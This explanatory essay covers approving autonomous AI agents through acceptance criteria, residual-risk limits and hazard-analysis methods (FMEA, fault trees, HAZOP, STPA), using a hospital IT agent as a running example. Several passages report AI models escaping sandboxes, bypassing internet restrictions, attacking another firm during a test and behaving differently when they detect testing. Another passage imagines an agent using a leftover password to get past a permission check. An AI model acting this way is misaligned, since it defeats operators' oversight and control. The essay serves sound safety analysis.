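# Approving autonomous AI agents whose failures cannot all be listed: acceptance criteria and independent review

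## Why autonomous agents are hard to approve

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A chatbot asked about a trip writes an itinerary, while an agent compares fares, buys the tickets and puts the dates in a calendar. Before an organisation uses an agent, someone has to approve it, and that person needs grounds for judging it safe enough. Suppose a hospital is considering an agent to maintain its computers. The agent would install security updates, restart machines, reset passwords and clear full disks, mostly at night.

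The terms for that judgement come from safety engineering, and a gas cooker illustrates them. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as unburnt gas collecting in the kitchen. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system or one of its parts goes wrong, such as a valve leaking when the knob points to "off". A safeguard is anything that prevents, stops or limits harm without relying on the good behaviour of whoever is at the controls. A device that cuts off the gas when the flame goes out is a safeguard, but the cook's habit of checking the knobs is not. Likewise, the good behaviour that a developer has trained into an AI agent is not a safeguard. Safeguards for an agent include withholding a permission from it and having a technician who can disconnect it.

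Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, such as the small chance of an explosion in a kitchen that has both the cut-off device and a gas alarm. Approving an agent means accepting its residual risk for a stated use, which requires some idea of how large that risk is. Engineers usually estimate it by listing the ways the system can fail, judging how likely and how harmful each one is, adding safeguards, and totalling the risk that remains. The total leaves out unlisted failures, meaning failures of a kind that nobody had written down before they occurred, so it can be lower than the actual risk in the hospital.

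### Three demands from older industries

People who want stricter approval of AI agents often borrow three requirements from industries that have long used dangerous machinery: a documented design for the worst failure, fault tolerance, and independent expert review.

Worst-case design comes from nuclear licensing. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission required applicants to assume a major accident and show that people outside the plant would still receive less than a fixed dose of radiation. The standard case became a break in the largest pipe of the cooling system. Engineers call the accidents a plant must withstand its design basis. The corresponding requirement for an agent is to start from the worst outcome it could produce and limit it, whatever the cause.

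Fault tolerance, the ability to remain safe after a stated number of parts have failed, comes from aviation and spaceflight. European rules for large aeroplanes forbid any design in which a single failure can be catastrophic. NASA's stricter standard for space shuttle cargo required that no combination of two failures or operator errors could cause a catastrophe.

The demand for review carries weight because of the Piper Alpha disaster, in which explosions and fire on a North Sea oil platform killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British chemical plants on land already wrote something similar. The operator thus had the burden of proof, and someone else judged whether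 the operator had met it. Review is independent when the developer does not control the reviewers' pay, positions or findings.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, asked the AI industry to work in this older way. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October, in the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In three and a half years at the company, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

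The former OpenAI employee's models are nuclear power plants and busy airports, where "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" keep an ordinary human mistake from ending in disaster. Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presents this as a call for regulation, but the passage the article quotes is about how companies run their own laboratories.

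Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, sees what goes wrong, and strengthens the safeguards. He writes that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that the stakes of the resulting failures rise with the capability of the technology (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). Developers who work this way discover faults when their systems fail, so the approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). Robinson argues that the worst such failure, an irreversible loss of control over AI systems, would do much more harm than any single reactor meltdown (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). Because nobody could correct that mistake and try again, he asks for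 "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

In the version that Asianet Newsable prints, his statement that the time for trial and error is over opens with "If this is the situation", a condition that the headlines omit. Trial and error is still a sensible method for mistakes that someone will notice and can undo. It is acceptable for the hospital to find out by experience that its agent restarts the wrong printer, but not that the agent will take down the patient monitors in intensive care. An approver who accepts the argument therefore still has to sort the failures that the hospital could reverse from those that it could not.

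According to The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also told Bloomberg it is working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. But a pause helps only if someone recognises the need for it in time, and Robinson worries about failures that nobody recognises until they have happened.

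His own position has a difficulty too. He writes of careful engineering that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", a line Constantin quotes. Yet, as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* sets out, he asks for more than companies drawing on the safety expertise of other fields. He also wants researchers to develop new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. If that new science is needed, people in other fields don't fully know how to engineer these systems carefully either.

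The nuclear and aviation industries learned much of what they now know through disasters that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware points out. They built their lists of failures by trial and error over decades, and the lists stayed useful because each new pump or aircraft engine tended to fail in much the same ways as the last one. It is doubtful that new AI agents will fail in much the same ways as earlier ones.

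### A relay, a valve and an agent

A relay is a switch that one electric circuit uses to open or close another. It can fail to close when it should, or its contacts can weld together so that it fails to open. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. Each device has a few other ways to fail, but a competent engineer can list them all on a single sheet, and makers and operators have records from large numbers of units showing how often each failure occurs. Heat and vibration change these rates but seldom introduce new kinds of failure.

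Exhaustive checking is possible with parts like these. A protection system with 100 relays, each of which can fail in two ways, has 200 possible single failures. The relays form 4,950 pairs, and each pair can fail in four combinations, which makes 19,800 double failures. A computer can trace the consequences of all these failures in an afternoon.

The hospital's agent has no such sheet. Suppose it can choose among 20 actions at each step and a job takes ten steps. That makes 20 to the power of 10, or about ten trillion, possible sequences, and a tester who ran one every second would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. This count overstates the problem in one way, since most of the sequences are pointless and many of the rest have the same effect. But real agents have far more than 20 actions (one that can write a command has practically no limit), and the same sequence may be harmless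 one day and do great harm the next, when a different machine is in use.

The relay engineer's method already worked less well for ordinary software. A program does not wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes that were present from the start. Still, a reviewer can read the program before it runs. An agent works out its sequence of actions during the job, in response to what it finds, so a reviewer cannot read its plan before approving it.

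### Why the list stays incomplete

Sometimes people know a kind of failure but cannot list every instance of it. Everyone at the hospital will write down "restarts a machine that is in use", but they cannot list every case: the machine that is sending a scan to the surgeon, the one that looks idle while a laboratory analyser waits for its reply, the pair of servers that back each other up and must never restart together. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that its commercial model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, in 1.5% of test runs. The percentage measures how often this known kind of failure occurred in those tests, but does not show which routes a later attempt might take. This form of incompleteness is still the easiest to handle, because a safeguard can act on the whole kind of failure at once. If the hospital's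 system refuses to restart any machine that supports a patient, it covers cases that nobody imagined, provided that the hospital's record of those machines is correct.

In other cases, a whole kind of failure is missing from the list. It is hard to give a fair example, because a failure can be listed once someone has described it. But suppose the hospital's agent leaves a note reading "bed 4 out of service until morning", meaning the computer at bed 4. A separate program that plans admissions reads the note and marks the bed as closed, so a patient waits in the corridor. The approvers had considered wrong restarts, lost files and stolen passwords, but not harm from an accurate note that another program misreads, so they had no safeguard against it. Asking them to be more thorough helps up to a point, but nobody can tell from the list alone how much is still missing.

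A list of failures can also be complete on the day of approval and wrong a month later. The supplier may replace the model behind the agent with a newer version. The hospital may give the agent a new tool, such as one that controls the pharmacy refrigerators, where clearing a fault by switching the unit off could spoil the vaccines. Nurses may begin to send it requests that only technicians used to send, in less precise language. Even if the agent stays the same, the hospital may take over a clinic whose machines have the same names as its own. A relay's surroundings can also change when someone moves it to another cabinet, but few buyers receive a different relay under the same part number. An approval of an agent therefore has to specify which model, tools, users and surroundings it covers, and it is no longer justified when any of them changes enough to matter.

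An agent's skill at solving problems can itself cause failures. Suppose an agent has to install an update on a hospital's computer by six in the morning, but the disk is full. To make room, it deletes a large folder that nobody has opened for a year, which is the hospital's archive of old scans. Or suppose the installer requires administrator rights that the agent lacks, and the agent gets past this safeguard with a password that a technician left in a script. No component has broken in either case. The harm comes from the agent's ability to work around obstacles, which is also what makes it useful.

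Real systems have done similar things. Asianet Newsable mentions an OpenAI model that bypassed the restrictions on its internet access, and in July 2026 a swarm of the company's agents attacked the AI firm Hugging Face during a test. If a safeguard stops 99 in every 100 random faults, such as those caused by a worn relay, an engineer can plan for the one that gets through. An agent that tries another route after each refusal may well find that remaining gap by itself. A more capable agent can find more routes, which makes the list of possible failures longer. According to Robinson, as reported by The Straits Times, models are also getting better at detecting that they are in a test and may behave differently after deployment. Testing will not reveal failures that occur only outside the test.

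All three demands were developed around lists of possible failures. A design basis is a set of accidents that somebody thought of. An engineer who designs for two failed parts must first define a part and its failure, and neither definition is obvious when the agent has used its own reasoning to obtain a stranger's password. A reviewer can check the argument about every hazard in a safety case and still miss the note about bed 4, because the safety case doesn't list it. The demands may still be useful for agents, since a limit on the worst outcome, for example, might hold against causes that nobody has identified. Whoever approves the hospital's agent needs to know which of the three demands still work when the list is incomplete.

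## Setting the criteria for acceptable risk

An acceptance criterion is a condition, set in advance, that a system must meet before anyone may deploy it. Independent review depends on such criteria, because a reviewer cannot find an agent too dangerous unless someone has said how much danger is too much. "The agent must not endanger patients" is a poor criterion, because nobody could show before deployment that the agent had failed it. "The agent's login must work at only one hospital on any given night" is better, because a technician can check it in ten minutes and could find that the agent fails.

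### What the approval covers

Acceptance criteria have to apply to a clearly defined system and use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, approves each release of its driving system. The company approves one configuration of hardware and software, in one type of vehicle and for one use, and specifies the driving conditions, cities and fleet size. It also caps the fleet's mileage, because more driving does more harm at the same risk per mile.

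Suppose the hospital belongs to a group of ten, with 5,000 computers in total, and one agent will maintain them all. It will do 2,000 tasks a day, or 730,000 a year. The group has to write down the agent's operating limits, meaning the tasks, tools, permissions and surroundings for which it approves the agent. The agent uses one named version of the model. It may install updates from the group's own server, restart machines, reset passwords and delete temporary files, but it may not touch backups or administrator accounts. Only the group's technicians may send it requests. It works only on machines in the current inventory, does no more than 2,000 tasks a day, and needs a new approval after 12 months. The model version is probably the hardest limit to keep fixed. Suppliers can update a model without changing its name, so the group needs a contract that lets it keep the version it approved.

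Most changes during the 12 months will be small, and a full new approval for each would be excessive. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, has a workable rule for this. After any modification, the minimum is to check how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be a simple statement that the old assessment still applies, or a plan for showing safety again. In the hospitals, the simple statement would be enough for a new printer driver but not for a new model behind the agent, since nobody could say which of the old test results still held.

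Approvers can also specify the events that would end an approval. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company records the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold.

### Numerical limits

Aviation has the best-known numerical criteria. The FAA grades each failure condition (the effect on the aeroplane of one or more failures) by severity, and requires more severe conditions to be less probable.

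| Severity | Effect on people aboard | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

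With a scale like this, people must decide how bad an outcome is before they argue about how likely it is, and a second engineer can check the arithmetic. The last figure is a problem for AI agents because it depends on an assumed number of failure conditions. In the 1960s the British regulator, preparing to certify Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. It therefore wanted systems to cause severe accidents less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one in a billion hours.

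The limit for each condition controls the total only if the list has no more than 100 entries. With 1,000 conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be ten times what the regulator wanted. Nobody knows how many entries an agent's list would have, so a regulator can infer little about the overall risk from a limit on each listed failure.

The FAA applies its probability figures only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and it will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For complex systems whose states nobody can fully determine, manufacturers may instead follow a disciplined process for finding design errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Aviation also has a precedent for doing without a number when the circumstances cannot all be listed. For some cabin safety equipment, the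 FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability calculation, because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation.

The hospital group can avoid some of this difficulty by setting a limit on an outcome instead of on each failure. If one hospital loses its patient monitors and prescribing system, it can divert ambulances to its neighbours, but if several lose them on the same night, the neighbours can't help. The group's board and senior clinicians therefore decide that the agent may cause the loss of clinical systems at more than one hospital at once no more than once in 100 years on average. This limit covers every failure that leads to that outcome, including unlisted ones. The agent performs 73 million tasks in 100 years, so the limit is about 1.4 such losses per 100 million tasks.

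The limit of once in 100 years is a judgement about how much risk patients should have to bear, not the result of a calculation. The people making that judgement should know that it means a chance of about 1% in each year and nearly 10% over ten years. If the agent's workload doubled to 4,000 tasks a day, the group would have to halve the limit per task. If 50 such groups each ran an agent that only just met the criterion, one of them would have a loss of this kind about every two years.

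### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must meet a different kind of criterion, one with no fixed number. They must reduce a risk until reducing it further would take a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains this test in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). The definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine, in which the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

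Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the British test can require an employer to pay for a measure that costs more than it is worth. The larger the risk, the larger the excess can be. The employer also has to justify leaving a measure out.

Suppose the agent could update all ten hospitals in one night, or one hospital a night for ten nights. The slower schedule leaves some machines without a security update for nine more days, which might be too long for an urgent update. But it gives the staff a day to notice damage at the first hospital before the agent reaches the second. For routine updates, the group would almost certainly have to choose the slower schedule. It would not need to know which mistake the agent might make, because the delay limits the damage from most mistakes. Measures with such small drawbacks can pass the test even when the list of failures is incomplete.

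Expensive measures are harder to judge because their cost must be weighed against the risk, and nobody can estimate the risk from unlisted failures. HSE usually avoids the calculation by comparing an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice of its own, the employer must follow existing practice as far as it applies and then weigh further measures from first principles. AI agents are that new, so it will often be hard to refute a supplier who calls a safeguard disproportionate. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so an agent could have every reasonably practicable safeguard and still be too dangerous. British practice therefore treats some levels of risk as intolerable, and the hospital group needs its limit of once in 100 years as well as the duty to reduce risk further where it reasonably can.

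### No worse than the people it replaces

Most hospitals would naturally ask whether the agent is at least as safe as the technicians who do the work now. In automated driving, this kind of criterion is called "positive risk balance". It requires, roughly, that the automated system cause less harm overall than human drivers do. *Risk Management Core* (2023) gives it as an example of how to define unreasonable risk.

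Waymo compares its system with human drivers in two ways, according to Favarò and colleagues. In scenarios where another road user creates a conflict, it compares the system with a reference model, such as a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. This is a higher standard than the average motorist. Waymo also predicts its collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with human rates, which it adjusts to describe comparable driving.

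A comparison like this is easy to explain to the public, and the approver does not have to defend an absolute number. It also takes into account that refusing the agent leaves the existing risk in place. But an agent's mistakes can be distributed very differently from human mistakes. Say the technicians wrongly restart a machine in use 3 times in every 1,000 restarts, and the agent only once. The technicians' errors occur one at a time, at different sites, but an agent that misreads an update notice may make the same error at all ten hospitals in one night. Its worst night can therefore be far worse than the technicians', even though its average error rate is lower.

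The human record is little help for such rare events. If the technicians have gone 15 years without disabling two hospitals at once, their true rate could be once in 100 years, which gives an 86% chance of 15 years without such a failure. It could also be once in 20 years, which gives a 47% chance. The comparison with the human record works for frequent errors, and the group should use it there.

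### Capability thresholds and the EU rules

AI developers tend to write criteria for a model's abilities before they consider any particular use. OpenAI's framework sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. It also covers a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, but sets no tiers for it, and the company calls its approach there exploratory. For loss of control, a model reaches the second tier when it matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests with scores fixed in advance, and a high enough score indicates that the model may have reached a new tier. The company treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may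 bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

Developers can test for a capability before it harms anyone and without estimating the probability of an accident, which is an advantage when the failures are unknown. But a capability is only part of a risk. The hospital's agent could restart the wrong pair of servers without any skill at deception, and a far more capable model with permission only to read log files might be harmless. When a model reaches a tier, OpenAI still has to decide whether to deploy it by judging whether the safeguards bring the residual risk to an acceptable level, and the framework contains no figure for that level. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so a hospital could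 use them to choose between models but hardly to approve an agent.

OpenAI (2026) presents the framework as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements, including the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI. The Code's provisions on acceptance cover models with systemic risk, in practice the most advanced ones. Companies that sign it commit to specifying acceptance criteria, determining whether a model's risks are acceptable, and deciding on that basis whether to continue its development, sale or use. They choose the acceptable level themselves, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must define measurable tiers beforehand, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. Signing is optional because a company may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers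 begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Act's own rule on residual risk is in Article 9, which covers systems the EU classes as high-risk. Their providers must reduce risk until they can judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable. They must also test against metrics and probability thresholds they defined beforehand. Article 9 sets no numerical limit and leaves the judgement largely to the provider. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that maintains computers may well belong to neither group, and the hospitals would then have to write their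 criteria without Article 9.

### Several criteria judged together

Makers of self-driving cars have thought about approval for longer than most developers of AI agents, but Waymo (2025) reports that they still have no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. Waymo itself uses twelve criteria. Some concern the driving, including predicted collisions, conflict avoidance, compliance with traffic rules, and behavior around pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the engineers' work, such as whether they have finished the hazard analyses, resolved the bugs, and addressed cybersecurity weaknesses. Favarò and colleagues argue that no single method covers every source of risk, and that nobody can yet combine the risks from different sources into one total.

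Two of the criteria would suit an agent well. One covers vehicles that stop or get stranded, because a car that halts whenever it is unsure can block a fast road. Similarly, an agent that refuses every doubtful update leaves the hospital's computers open to attack. The other covers situations with a high potential for injury, including how often Waymo's engineers are still discovering new ones. If they keep finding them, that suggests the list has gaps, which no limit on the listed failures would reveal.

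A set of criteria captures more than one number can, but it is also harder for a system to fail. At Waymo, no criterion formally takes priority over the others, and a finding of unacceptable risk seldom rests on one bad indicator, although single events have blocked releases. Favarò and colleagues publish no targets because, they argue, industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the judgement is. In the hospitals, thousands of flawless password resets might seem to make up for a doubtful result on containing damage. The group can prevent this by deciding beforehand which criteria can block approval on their own, and the limit on losing several hospitals at once should be one of them.

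### Autonomy that nobody should grant

All these criteria assume that some evidence could justify approval. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption for fully autonomous agents. They distinguish five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which functions to use, when and how, but people have defined those functions. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond the constraints people set in advance.

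"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws on statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies, news reports and research, and sorts the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values. It found that risks to safety, security and privacy grew as people gave up more control. Some benefits also grew, such as help with tasks, but the paper found no clear benefit of full autonomy. It acknowledges that others want fully autonomous systems to study human intelligence, offset human error or solve problems such as hunger, but argues that even very advanced AI should leave people some control.

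The study does not measure how much harm occurs at each level of autonomy. It makes a reasonable case that risk rises with autonomy, but a weaker one for putting the boundary exactly at writing code. Short scripts are ordinary maintenance work, and a script that runs inside an isolated copy of a machine endangers nobody. The risk depends largely on how firm the surrounding constraints are.

A ban on agents running commands they have written is useful as an acceptance criterion because an inspector can check it and it doesn't require a complete list of failures. Under such a ban, the hospital group could let its agent choose only from 40 approved operations. If none of the 40 can delete a folder, even indirectly, an agent looking for disk space can't delete the archive of old scans. Technicians would have to do any odd jobs that the operations don't cover. The ban also wouldn't have prevented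 the misunderstanding about bed 4, since leaving a note would surely have been an approved operation.

### How criteria go wrong

A criterion can fail because its wording is vague. Many policies promise to prevent "severe harm" without defining it. OpenAI defines it more precisely, to include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. But the definition covers only "foreseeable and material risks", which leaves out failures that nobody could have foreseen. The threshold is also meant for models with very many users. An outage that killed 12 patients at three hospitals would fall well below it.

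The hospital group therefore needs its own definitions. "Clinical systems" could mean the patient monitors, prescribing, laboratory results and imaging. A hospital has "lost" one when its staff cannot use it for 30 minutes, and two hospitals have lost them "at once" if the periods overlap. Without an exact time, people would have to argue after an outage about whether it counted. A shorter loss of monitors can also kill a patient, which is a reason to set a separate limit for shorter losses at a single hospital.

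People can also set the limit after they have seen the results. Suppose a trial of 10,000 tasks produces three wrong restarts, and the committee then decides that anything under five is acceptable. That limit does not test the agent, because the committee already knew the agent met it. This can happen without bad faith, since three errors can easily come to look normal to people who have spent months on a project. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation, and its Safety Board approves them separately from the release. The hospital group can sign and date its limits before the trial begins. It may still have good reason to change one later, for example if clinicians learn that an outage is more dangerous than they thought, but it should then record the reason and run a new trial.

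Finally, a limit can be so strict that no evidence could confirm it, and the group's own limit has this fault. An agent that exactly met the limit would have about a 99% chance of going a year without a multi-hospital loss. An agent five times too dangerous would still have about a 95% chance, so a first year without such a loss is almost no evidence that the agent meets the limit. Aircraft engineers cannot observe a rate of one failure in a billion hours either, but they can often calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts, which nobody has for an agent's reasoning.

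The group should still keep the number as a measure of how much the safeguards must achieve. But it also needs criteria that an inspection or a short test can settle. Two such criteria are that the agent's login works at only one hospital on any night, and that a technician can cut the agent off within five minutes, as demonstrated in three unannounced drills. An agent that meets both may still pose a risk above 1.4 in 100 million per task, but if it fails either one, the approver has a clear reason to refuse.

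## Searching for failures and estimating what was missed

The group's limit on losing several hospitals at once also covers unlisted failures, but a good list is still useful because staff can build a safeguard against each failure they find before the agent is deployed. Safety engineers have several methods for searching systematically. They can also use the failures seen in a trial to estimate how many kinds have yet to appear.

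### Working from the parts and from the harm

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail, what would happen next, and what would prevent the harm. They deal first with the failures that are most harmful, most frequent or hardest to notice. Three rows of the hospital group's worksheet might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Safeguard |
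|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of machines | Omits that a machine supports a patient | Agent restarts the machine during treatment | Hospital's system refuses to restart machines that support patients |
| Update server | Sends a damaged update | Machine does not start again | Trial on a spare machine |
| Language model | Misreads a request | Agent resets the wrong person's password | Technician confirms the name |

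The first row shows that the hospital's system looks up which machines support patients in the same inventory that the agent uses, so one missing entry both misleads the agent and disables the safeguard. The third row is less useful because "misreads a request" covers more errors than anyone could list.

FMEA tends to miss harm that arises while every part works. Suppose the agent restarts only computers that have been idle for 20 minutes, and a laboratory analyser takes 30 minutes to process a sample while its computer sits idle. Both work as their designers intended, but the agent restarts the computer before the analyser has finished and ruins the sample.

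To build a fault tree, engineers work backwards from a harm. They write it at the top, here "two hospitals lose clinical systems at once", and ask what could directly cause it. They join causes with "or" if any one of them is enough and with "and" if all of them must occur together, then repeat the question for each cause. One branch is an update whose fault shows only after some days, when several hospitals have already installed it. That requires both a faulty update and a test that misses the fault. On another branch, the engineers find that the second hospital's prescribing system depends on a login server in the first hospital's basement. An agent that can log in only at the first hospital could therefore disable systems at both by restarting that server.

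Engineers can also use fault trees to calculate how often a failure is likely to happen. Suppose the chance of a delayed fault in any night's update is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the tests miss it is 1 in 50. If the two are independent, multiplying them gives a chance of 1 in 50,000 each night, or about once in 137 years, which is within the group's limit of once in 100 years. If the agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each night of restarting the login server, adding that raises the total to about once in 23 years. Moving that server out of the agent's reach would therefore reduce the risk more than testing updates better.

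But somebody has to choose the harm at the top of the tree. Nobody would have chosen "a patient waits in a corridor because a program misread a note", so this method misses the failure involving the note about bed 4.

### Guide words and unsafe commands

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) might have caught this failure. Chemical engineers developed the method to examine flows through pipes. A team takes one intended step at a time and applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "late", "reverse" and "other than". For the step "the agent leaves the technicians a note about a machine that is out of service", "no" gives a missing note, "late" gives a note that arrives after the shift has changed, and "other than" raises the possibility that someone other than a technician reads it. A person from admissions may well remember that their program reads those notes, but without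 that person in the room, the team would probably miss the problem and move on to the next word.

HAZOP teams usually consider one deviation in one step at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over many normal steps. Suppose the agent frees disk space each night by moving files to a neighbouring machine, as its instructions allow. After 60 nights the neighbouring disk is full and the imaging system stops, even though the agent worked as intended every night.

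System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. First, analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands what, and what information comes back. Third, they consider four ways each command could be unsafe: it is not given when needed, it is given when it would do harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

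One command in the hospitals is "cut off the agent", which a technician gives after seeing trouble on a monitoring screen. When the analysts consider how this command could come too late, they find that the screen refreshes only every 15 minutes. The group's three drills measure whether a technician can cut the agent off within five minutes, but they don't include the wait for the screen. The group could pass all three and the agent could still do damage for 20 minutes. Engineers who go through a list of parts can easily overlook this fault, because every part works and only feedback is missing.

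STPA covers only the controllers that the analysts put in the diagram. If the scanners' manufacturer also updates them remotely at night and nobody at the group's head office knows, the analysis will miss the possibility that the manufacturer and the agent update the same scanner on the same night.

### STPA on an imagined AI company

Mylius tried the method on a scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety case. In the scenario, an AI company does its own research with an agent it doesn't fully trust, and the concern is that the agent will leak the company's secret code. Mylius followed up one of six possible losses and one of 18 hazards. He then selected four unsafe commands and worked out one way each could arise.

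One of the four was a late shutdown, in which the safety team notices an attempt to take the code but lets the agent carry on because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. In another, a software bug causes a reset of the agent's memory to fail, and nothing is in place to confirm that the reset worked. The late shutdown would be hard to find by examining components, and the original sketch of the safety case had not made such factors explicit.

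The comparison is weak, though, because that sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Nobody analysed the same company with FMEA or HAZOP, and no real company supplied details of its systems. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have led to similar results. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is better evidence that STPA is worth the effort, although the count of preventable incidents relies on hindsight.

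Mylius's criticism of current practice is better supported. AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but he found no systematic method in them for identifying hazards. A reviewer can't easily check what a workshop covered. With STPA, the reviewer can at least see which commands the analysts considered and which they left out. However, the 18 hazards in his demonstration came from a threat model he assumed at the start, so even STPA begins with a list that someone had to think of.

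### Known and unknown situations

ISO's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards in cars that arise without a broken part. It complements an older standard on component failures. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), it deals with incomplete requirements and technical limitations, either of which may cause dangerous behaviour in a specific circumstance, called the "triggering condition". For example, a camera with no fault may fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun.

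ISO 21448 sorts situations, which it calls scenarios, by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Applied to the hospitals, the division looks like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Agent restarts an office computer at 3 a.m. | Agent restarts a computer that supports a patient |
| **Unknown** | Agent restarts a forgotten machine that nobody uses | Agent's note about bed 4, before anyone had thought of it |

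The engineers try to shrink both unsafe groups. An unknown unsafe situation becomes known when they discover it, and safe if they then find a remedy. They can examine the known situations one by one. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that for the unknown ones, they have to show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) states that the residual risk from unknown situations must also meet the acceptance criteria, and that the maker must keep monitoring vehicles on the road.

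Unlike a worksheet of parts, this division lets the approval account for unlisted failures. But the size of each category reflects how many situations it contains, not their risk, so the hospital group could discover 500 unknown ways for its agent to restart the wrong printer and be hardly any safer.

Finding enough triggering conditions to be confident in a system may also be too expensive, even if every known hazard has a remedy. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns of a "heavy tail", in which a great many of these conditions are each very rare but together matter. Agents probably have a heavier tail than cars. An engineer can describe much of a road scene by its layout, the weather and the movements of other road users, but no comparably short description covers everything an agent might read in a note or a log file.

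### How a catalogue of agent failures aged

Developers can start from a published catalogue of failures, the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, of Microsoft's AI red team (staff who attack the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses), published it in April 2025 and describe their work as a failure mode and effects analysis. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team collected failures from tests of the company's own agents, had groups across Microsoft check them, and interviewed outside developers.

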